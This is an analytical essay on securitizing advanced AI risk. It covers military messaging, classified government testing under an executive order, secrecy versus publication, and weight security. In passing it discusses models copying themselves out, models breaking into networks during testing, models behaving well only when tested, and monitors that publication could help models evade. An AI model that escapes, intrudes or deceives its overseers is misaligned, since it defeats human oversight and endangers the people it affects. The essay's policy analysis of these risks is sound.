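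People who saw AI as risky were somewhat more likely to support its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that some of these people think a dangerous technology is one their country needs to have. A single survey cannot show that fear caused the support, and people who fear job losses or fake videos may not be thinking about loss of control. Still, a general who convinced the public that AI was dangerous might increase public support for military AI.

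### How a danger becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how this happens with a theory they call securitization. Someone with standing, such as a president or a general, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. This is only an attempt at securitization, and it succeeds if the audience accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secret programmes, emergency spending or limits on private business. The audience may be the public, a legislature or a small circle of officials.

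Securitization theory leaves open whether the threat is real, because people may treat an imaginary danger as a security issue and never treat a real one that way. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally regarded securitization as a failure of normal politics because it cuts debate short, and they preferred to return issues to ordinary bargaining where possible.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to advanced AI. Abstract threats are easier to securitize because people have no direct experience that contradicts the warning. Competition between great powers also makes audiences more receptive. If governments moved advanced AI into classified programmes, such claims would be even harder to challenge. On this account, a general could probably persuade an audience that loss of control is a security threat, but it is unclear what that audience would then agree to.

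Whether military backing would make the risk more credible depends largely on whose survival the speaker says is at stake. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presented advanced AI as a contest for national security. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers failed to remove existential threats during the twentieth century. He found that they tended to fail when a story about protecting the nation won out over one about protecting humanity. The standard example is nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union refused, and both countries went on to build thousands of bombs.

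Describing advanced AI as a threat to the nation leads to different policies than describing it as a threat to everyone, even when people agree about the danger. Leaders who see a threat to the nation have a reason to get the technology before a rival does, but winning that race doesn't help if the technology endangers everyone, including the country that builds it first. Hobson (2023) notes in *Existential security* that security has traditionally been a concept attached to the state. Because officers have a duty to defend a particular country, audiences will tend to hear them as warning of a threat to the nation, whatever they say.

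Disagreement about the danger makes the national version more likely to win. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarises a study of the atomic bomb's early history, when people disputed whether it threatened humanity or required extraordinary measures. People now dispute the same questions about AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends avoiding the problem by treating AI as a risk to manage through ordinary policy. That would keep debate open, but it would also give up the emergency powers that some advocates think they will need.

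In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht examines a strategy in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. The strategy assumes that security agencies will soon play a leading role in AI. As the title implies, planning on that assumption may help make it true.

### The climate precedent

In 2007 eleven retired American generals and admirals, advising the research organisation CNA, called climate change a "threat multiplier". The phrase presented warming as something that worsens familiar problems such as hunger, refugees and weak governments, so officers could discuss it without becoming environmentalists. The Pentagon put climate change into its main strategy review in 2010 and was using a version of the phrase by 2014. The military also had practical reasons for concern. Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021) recount in *A call to arms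 for climate change?* that the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, flooded ten times a year by 2017. In March 2019 floodwater covered part of the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base, the home of Strategic Command.

Motta and colleagues also tested whether soldiers could persuade people who doubted climate science. In May 2019 they gave about 1,700 American adults one of five short articles. In four of them, either a scientist or an ordinary soldier warned about the danger climate change poses to either the environment or national security. The fifth was about the history of baseball. Among the most conservative readers, 16 per cent of those who read the baseball article believed that humans cause climate change, compared with 38 per cent of those who read the soldier's article on national security. The shares who were very concerned were 19 and 31 per cent, but this difference did not meet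 the usual standard of statistical significance.

A rise of 22 points is large for one short article, but if about one American in seven is strongly conservative, it would add only three points to the national total. The researchers measured opinions immediately after people read the article, and they acknowledge that the effect might fade within days. None of the articles changed conservatives' support for policies such as limits on power-station emissions.

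Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, found a similar gap between belief and support for policy. They showed 1,850 people a warning about climate change that focused on either the environment or national security, and attributed it to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or nobody. Attributing the warning to military leaders strengthened people's belief that climate change threatens national security, but had no effect on their support for laws promoting renewable energy, even though the warning had called for more renewable energy.

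When climate scientists warned that climate change threatened national security, readers became less likely to believe that the climate was changing and less willing to support new laws. Bolsen and colleagues had expected messages to work best when they matched the speaker's expertise, and this result partly fits. Doubters may likewise have less trust in AI researchers who borrow the language of national defence.

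Another experiment found that naming the Pentagon could make Republicans rate climate policy as less important. Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, had 1,053 people rate the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10. Some first read a paragraph about security, human rights or the environment, with or without its official source. No paragraph raised the average rating. Republicans who saw a paragraph with its source, which was the Department of Defense for the security paragraph, gave ratings about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who had read nothing.

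The sample was small for a finding about one party. Each version had about 150 readers, so if a quarter of them were Republicans, the finding compares groups of fewer than 40 people. The environmental paragraph, from the National Academy of Sciences, did even worse, so Republicans may have disliked official sources generally. The timing may also matter, because Singh and Swanson ran the experiment in March 2015, when the Department of Defense was speaking for the Obama administration, whereas Motta's article came from an individual soldier with no obvious political motive.

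How a speaker describes the threat also matters. Gainous and Merry, in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three kinds of security message. The strongest, about energy dependence, made Republicans more concerned about the climate and Democrats less concerned. Persuading one party can therefore alienate the other, which is a greater danger for AI because the parties start out in agreement.

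All but one of these experiments gave people a warning without a rebuttal. The exception, *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, by McCright, Charters and colleagues, added a message denying climate change. With that message included, four appeals, including one about national security, had little or no effect, while the denial reduced belief in climate change, especially among conservatives. An officer who warned about loss of control would also face a rebuttal, and it might come from the Pentagon, whose top AI officer has already opposed a unilateral slowdown.

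Changes of president showed how much the Pentagon's concern about the climate depended on its political leaders. President Trump's national security strategy of 2017 left climate change off its list of threats. Under President Biden, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin said in 2021 that few threats deserved to be called existential and that the climate crisis did. After Trump returned to office, Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, wrote in March 2025 that the department "does not do climate change crap", and the department cancelled climate programmes and studies. The sea level at Norfolk had not fallen, and some engineers presumably went on raising piers and moving electrical equipment, but after 18 years the Pentagon no longer lent the issue any prestige.

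### Two critics of the security argument

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think that talk of existential risk has already made military systems less safe. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, and society should decide how much harm it will tolerate. That limit is the risk threshold, and engineers must show that the system stays within it. On one common four-grade scale for safety equipment, equipment in the lowest grade may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and equipment in the highest no more than one time in 10,000.

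No democratic process has set such thresholds for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations have chosen their own. Khlaaf and West say these groups have also changed the meaning of established terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. AI developers now use the term when they argue, for example, that a model will not try to undermine their safety measures, without giving a permitted failure rate or defining "undermine". Red-teaming used to mean staging an attack on an organisation to test its defences, but AI developers use it to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful. Neither of the AI developers' exercises can show that a model is fit to help choose targets, just as no general test of "vehicles" could certify an airliner.

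The paper's main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. The task force assessed broad capabilities instead of starting from military safety standards, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and advised against using them in operations. Khlaaf and West fear that officials who see an AI-approved label will field systems that kill soldiers and civilians by mistake. Since civilian industries borrow military standards, lower standards could also spread to hospitals and power stations.

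Khlaaf and West make a good case that the vocabulary has become looser, but a weaker case that fear of extinction loosened it. Competition with China would tempt officials to cut corners even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. They quote Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", and he was plainly not acting on a fear of losing control. Khlaaf and West would answer that talk of alignment made his remark possible by separating the word "safety" from the reliability that every officer wants.

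Advocates can accept much of this criticism. Apollo already proposes fixing an acceptable failure rate before testing, which addresses part of it, and officials who answer to Congress could choose the rate. Agreement would be harder to reach on general-purpose agents. Khlaaf and West hold that engineers can assess safety only for a particular use. An agent with access to many networks has no single use, but someone still has to decide whether to connect it.

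Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, worries about the effect on legislation. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if a lead gained by rushing would last, regulation slows companies down, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a head start is soon lost. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Without safeguards, every country is more exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

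Abiri's explanation of how the security argument defeats regulation resembles securitization theory. Legislators normally weigh a rule's benefits against its drawbacks and look for a compromise. Once they believe that national survival depends on leading in AI, any burden on a company seems to help the enemy. OpenAI, for example, told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the Senate of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI, and argued in the same testimony that pausing would hand power to adversaries. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content.

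These examples show that the argument is popular, but not how many votes it has changed. Many of the people quoted had commercial or ideological reasons to oppose regulation anyway. The argument also sometimes fails. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

Abiri's conclusion allows for military advocates, because he thinks AI is a real security problem that calls for stronger rules. An officer who testified that uncontrolled AI would endanger the United States even if an American company built it would be making Abiri's case. Such testimony would carry extra weight because it would be unexpected. Motta and colleagues cite research on support for wars which found that an endorsement counts for more when it goes against what people expect of the speaker. This effect would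 help an officer who asked to delay a system the military wanted, but not one who asked for a bigger budget to study the danger.

### Experts, foreign governments and Congress

AI researchers are the group least likely to defer to the military on this risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They know more about the technology than the Pentagon does, so its endorsement would give them little new evidence. Many also distrust the military. A 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found low trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, and much higher trust in scientific organisations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of AI has probably not helped. Military backing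 could bring researchers money and access, but using it to make the risk more credible might put some of them off.

Allied governments would be easier to persuade, since their armed forces already plan and train with the Americans. NATO adopted its first action plan on climate change and security in June 2021, five months after Biden took office. Several European members had wanted such a plan for years, so American support mostly removed an obstacle. Public opinion in allied countries would depend on what people there thought of the United States. Jungherr and colleagues found that British people who trusted the United States were more supportive of military AI, as were people in Europe who distrusted Russia. Both findings concern support for using AI, so they give little reason to expect allied publics to follow an American call for restraint.

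Rival governments would look for a hidden motive. At a United Nations Security Council debate on AI in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' development. Climate change met similar suspicion there in December 2021, when Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated it as a threat to international security and China abstained. Chinese officials might see a Pentagon warning about AI as an excuse for more export controls. They would have more reason to believe the warning if the Pentagon visibly gave something up, such as a programme it had been expected to want.

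Congress is the most promising audience, especially its Republican members. Researchers have seldom surveyed American policymakers about AI, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found only one earlier study, of 690 local officials. Votes on climate change give a better idea of how members might respond. In July 2017, while Trump was president, 46 House Republicans joined the Democrats to keep a climate provision in the annual defence bill. In the final act, Congress called climate change a direct threat to national security and ordered the Pentagon to identify the bases most at risk. The Pentagon reported in 2019 that more than half of its most important installations were vulnerable.

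The Republicans who voted for that provision agreed to study what climate change would do to the armed forces without agreeing to reduce emissions. Military backing for the AI concern would probably have a similar result. Congress might readily pay for deception tests, backup systems and emergency plans for military networks, because these protect troops and fit into the annual defence bill. But members who voted for the tests could still oppose limits on how private companies train frontier models, the equivalent of limits on emissions, by citing competition with China.

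## What would secrecy protect, and what would it cost?

The LessWrong author hoped that a defence agency could press AI companies to keep their advances secret. Something close to this may have happened in 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to the same report, the Trump administration then asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. Two days after the report, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

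If VandeHei is right, security officials tried to slow a line of AI research without a new law, and the public didn't hear about it for months. The officials were worried about theft and broken encryption rather than misalignment. Still, this is the closest example so far of what the LessWrong author hoped for.

### Four kinds of secret

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or train away its safeguards. Keeping weights secret benefits the owner, and also the public if the model is dangerous. Secrecy mainly hurts outside researchers who need to study a model's internal workings, but a developer can let them do that on its own computers without giving them a copy.

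Methods that raise capability, such as a more efficient way of training, are harder to guard because an engineer can take an idea to a new employer. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Keeping such methods secret helps whichever company is ahead and anyone who wants dangerous abilities to spread slowly, but it hurts smaller companies and universities.

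In evaluations of dangerous abilities, the questions and the results need different treatment. Keeping the questions secret helps everyone who relies on the test, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. If the results are also secret, criminals can't use them to choose a model, but banks and hospitals are left unsure what they have to defend against, and legislators can't check what companies tell them.

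Safety findings include ways to detect deception and evidence that a common training method causes it. A company may hide them to avoid embarrassment or to keep an advantage over its competitors. The one better reason for secrecy is that publishing a monitor may make it easier to evade, both for hackers and for models exposed to the paper. But secrecy leaves everyone else who trains powerful models worse off, along with everyone who would be harmed if one of those models escaped. Most military technology is worth keeping from a rival, but an American general has good reason to want Chinese developers to know how to control their own AI systems.

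### Guarding the weights

The case for military-grade protection is strongest for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, describes 38 ways to steal them and proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
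| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. Those agencies know how foreign spies work and have decades of experience countering them.

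One of the simpler defences is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 12 days to copy the model, which gives guards time to notice. The same limit would slow a misaligned model that tried to copy itself to another computer. So this part of the military's expertise helps against loss of control even if the people applying it are thinking only about spies.

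Congress has started to ask for that help. Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act tells the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Congress had given the centre a legal basis only a year earlier. Companies can ignore guidance, though, and the higher security levels are expensive. The security standards under Section 1513 of the same act have more force because the Pentagon must write them into its contracts. But purchasing rules could easily miss a company's most capable model, which it may not yet have sold to anyone. The President's June memorandum on national security also directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster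 on AI*).

Moving weights onto military networks would not necessarily make them safe. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* quotes *The Economist* on Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model got into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The remark is second-hand and omits the test conditions, but it suggests that government networks need the same security work as the companies' networks.

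None of these defences requires classifying safety findings. A laboratory can secure its model weights and still publish what it learns from studying them.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American experiment in secret AI testing began on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

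The same bodies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether an upcoming model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to fix their own weaknesses first. The order says this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

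Neither civilian body with technical expertise has much influence in this arrangement. The Commerce Department, which includes the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is only consulted. CISA is a full partner, but it has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025.

The order covers only the danger from hacking and does not mention misalignment, deception or biological weapons. An obedient model that was excellent at finding software flaws would exceed its threshold, but a model that systematically misled its developers would fall below it if it was poor at hacking. Hacking and misalignment do overlap, since a system that escaped human control would probably have to break into other computers to survive. Hacking tests therefore measure part of what a rogue system could do, but they reveal little about whether it would try.

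Developers give access voluntarily, but the NSA can apply the label without their consent. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public won't get the chance to comment on the criteria that it normally gets with a federal standard. Foreign governments may also object to their countries' developers handing a model to an American spy agency.

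### Six months of practice

The government became more secretive within a week of the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He welcomed the NSA's role but argued that published findings help the whole field, and that the centre's public work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about insecure models. The centre's web page now lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the pause either ended or did not cover Chinese models.

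The centre's position has weakened in other ways. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the centre's director left and that the White House did not list the centre as a participant in "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that also manages access to some advanced models.

The government soon began using compulsion alongside the voluntary system. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology executives complained that the decision had taken the best models "away from defenders". Parts of the NSA also lost access to a Mythos model. The administration later lifted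 the restrictions.

Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was not really free. This is a reasonable inference about motives. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which would be hard to reconcile with the order's promise of no licensing.

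Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished in September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same a month later.

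Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either. Models that anyone can download are exempt. During the review, officials must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

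Those rules suit a test for hacking tools better than a test for misalignment. The danger from hackers begins when they get the model, but a misaligned model can do harm before release. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before then, and the models that broke into other companies' networks did so during testing. A review in the last 30 days before release would come after such an incident.

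It is also unclear how regularly these reviews take place. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models". However, Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model through it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

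People who want AI to slow down might welcome a government that quietly holds back dangerous models. But nobody outside the system can tell whether officials held back the right ones, and companies cannot learn from a refusal that the government never explains.

### What outsiders lose

The encryption findings show how secrecy prevents replication. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that its researchers found with a Mythos model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that outsiders can check an attack like the first by running the code, which recovers secret keys from a weaker version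 of the scheme in a few hours. Checking a modest speed-up like the second may require a machine-readable proof, and an expert must still confirm that it proves the right statement.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. This time the companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible while banks and governments are still replacing the affected systems. But conflicting warnings about the findings rattled markets, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes, and investors could not judge the danger for themselves.

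Outsiders would find a secret safety result even harder to assess. Suppose a defence laboratory reports that its monitor catches 99 per cent of a model's attempts to deceive. To check this, other researchers would need the model, the test situations and the laboratory's definition of deception. If the tests were easy, the figure would mean little, and it might be years before anyone found out.

Many of the people best placed to spot such a mistake would not have access. A critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Under the present system, an engineer who trains a model may therefore not be able to find out how the government judged it.

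Clearances do not solve the problem entirely, since secret programmes show even cleared people only what they need for their own job. During the Second World War, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee stored enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army had kept the physics from them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his memoirs that a colleague noticed the danger on a visit, and that Los Alamos then sent Feynman to insist that the plant's staff be told. Something similar could happen if one classified project discovered that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, while another project was connecting the same model to a weapons network.

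Secrecy can also protect officials from blame. In 1948 an American bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to give the court its accident report, citing national security, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal in 1953. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained no important secrets about the equipment.

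The Center for American Progress worries about deliberate abuse as well as cover-ups. Because the framework is unpublished, it says, a president could secretly approve a friend's model and delay a rival company's, or give one political party early access. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank often opposes the administration, but future presidents of either party would have the same powers. Congress took a better approach with the steering committee on advanced AI, whose report must be public except for a secret annex.

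The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's errors. The paper proposes that research centres with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmarks independently, and that a civilian agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they depend on the Pentagon for much of their income, so they would be freer to criticise a company's model than the NSA's test.

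Verifying an international agreement would be harder still. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want proof that the other was complying. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the training and check that the fingerprints matched the developer's account. Such a system could keep most details private, but it works only for chips the inspectors know about. A defence ministry with classified data centres would have more chips to account for, and rivals may assume that a programme they cannot see is breaking the agreement.

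### The fight over public cryptography

The NSA tried to restrict a civilian science once before. Until the 1970s, governments did almost all serious research on codes in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The agency feared that open research would teach foreign governments to protect their messages and attack American ones.

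In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export laws. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after academics and the press protested. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried co-operation, and from 1981 researchers could send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. It asked for few, and some researchers never took part. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan directed agencies to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use formal classification where they needed control.

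Secrecy has delayed some discoveries, but not for very long. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out one form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT independently invented it in 1977. A more specialised secret, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, lasted longer. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 but kept quiet at the NSA's request, and academics published it in 1990.

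The same episode shows how secrecy affected public trust. IBM had designed the Data Encryption Standard with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it for civilian use in 1977. The NSA kept the reasons for parts of the design secret, and critics wrongly suspected that it had hidden a weakness there. Those parts made the cipher stronger against the secret attack. The real weakness was the key length, which outside experts could examine and correctly judged too short. The key had only 56 bits, so an attacker needed to try at most 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day, and in 1998 a campaign group built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

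Open research won that contest, and online banking and shopping depend on the results. The NSA had reason to worry, though. American intelligence may have lost a good deal when the agency could no longer read some messages, but the public cannot measure that loss.

In the passage quoted by Security Affairs, *The Economist* gives two reasons why AI may differ from encryption. AI has many more uses, and China is probably about a year behind in it, whereas good encryption eventually became available abroad. One can add that training a frontier model takes an enormous, expensive data centre, which a government can find and inspect, whereas a cryptographer in 1977 could make a major discovery with a pencil. So AI may be easier to control than mathematics was, and there is more at stake.

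Individual discoveries, though, may be harder to contain than before. In its joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) says the two companies found the encryption weaknesses separately in recent months, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. In the 1970s, a rival took four years to repeat the British discovery. If several companies now have models that can make the same discovery within months of each other, hiding a result delays rivals less. Even the bare announcement in December revealed to foreign code-breakers that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them, and that the newest encryption standards are not affected.

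### Publishing only the safety work

One compromise is to publish safety research and keep capability research secret. This would let every developer build safer systems while denying rivals the means to build more powerful ones, but it is hard to do because many results advance both safety and capability.

Training models with human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. They hoped this would help people convey goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Safety researchers had helped develop a technique that made the models far more useful and contributed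 to ChatGPT's success. In 2017 an official could have made a reasonable case for or against classifying it.

Other kinds of safety work have the same problem to different degrees. Methods for drawing out a model's full hacking ability are essential for testers but also useful to hackers. Studies of a model's inner workings might reveal how to make it more efficient. Evidence that a model can recognise when it is being tested matters a great deal to anyone relying on test results and is of little use to someone building a stronger model. A sensible reviewer would weigh how much a result would help a rival build something dangerous against how many developers need it to avoid an accident.

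In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because publishing them might speed up the development of powerful AI. Two years later it said that its main new line of research had made too little progress. Because most of the work was private, other researchers could not tell whether the ideas were bad or whether somebody outside the institute could have fixed them.

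Delaying publication is often better than preventing it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) describes how Anthropic handled the software vulnerabilities that its Mythos model had found by April 2026, more than 99 per cent of which were still unpatched. The company published cryptographic commitments and promised to release the details once patches were ready. To make such a commitment, a researcher runs the finding and some random text through a function that produces a short code, from which nobody can recover the finding. When the researcher later reveals the finding and the random text, anyone can rerun the function and check that the code matches.

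A defence laboratory could use commitments to prove that it knew about a flaw on a certain date, which would make failures harder to conceal. But a commitment does not show that the finding is correct, and the laboratory could leave out results it wanted to hide. The method also works best for faults that somebody will soon repair. If researchers found that all frontier models shared a tendency to deceive, there might be no patch to wait for, and withholding the finding would leave other developers to keep building models with the same fault.

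Officials reviewing the results would also have an incentive to classify too much, because releasing something dangerous can end their careers, while overclassifying rarely hurts them. Reagan's directive dealt with this by having agencies decide before awarding a grant whether the research needed classification. A defence funder could do the same today, leaving most interpretability work open from the start and restricting projects that build hacking agents. Some of those decisions would be wrong, because nobody knows in advance what a study will find.

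## Would armed forces respond with caution or by racing?

An advocate who wants to persuade a general that advanced AI is an existential risk has to argue that AI could become powerful enough to defeat humanity. A general who believes this may conclude that an obedient AI of that power could defeat China. This is the most serious objection to approaching defence institutions, because a military that reached that conclusion could spend more than anyone else on speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

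The general and the advocate agree that advanced AI would be powerful but disagree about whether it could be controlled. The first country to build such a system gains a decisive weapon if engineers can make it obey, and is the first to lose control if they can't. The claim about power is easier to believe because anyone can watch the models improve, while the claim about control depends partly on arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

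### Leung and Baum in 2018

Jade Leung and Seth Baum debated the objection at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Leung studied relations between technology companies and security agencies at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Baum was from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and had a background in nuclear weapons.

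In the transcript *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (Leung and Baum, 2018), Leung said people disagreed along two axes, the first of which was competence. Some people thought security agencies were too inept to make AI more dangerous even if they tried, while others thought they could build powerful AI or take control of somebody else's. Leung thought the agencies were more competent than people assumed, and that it was prudent to assume they were competent in any case.

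Her second question was whether these security agencies could absorb a warning about long-term risk, or would treat any news about AI as a way to gain an advantage over rivals. She saw plenty of precedent for agencies seeking an advantage, but none for their absorbing such a warning. She could imagine many more reasons why talking to them might do harm than reasons why it might help. She also doubted that outsiders could choose the right listeners, or that a warning would reach a decision-maker and lead to useful action.

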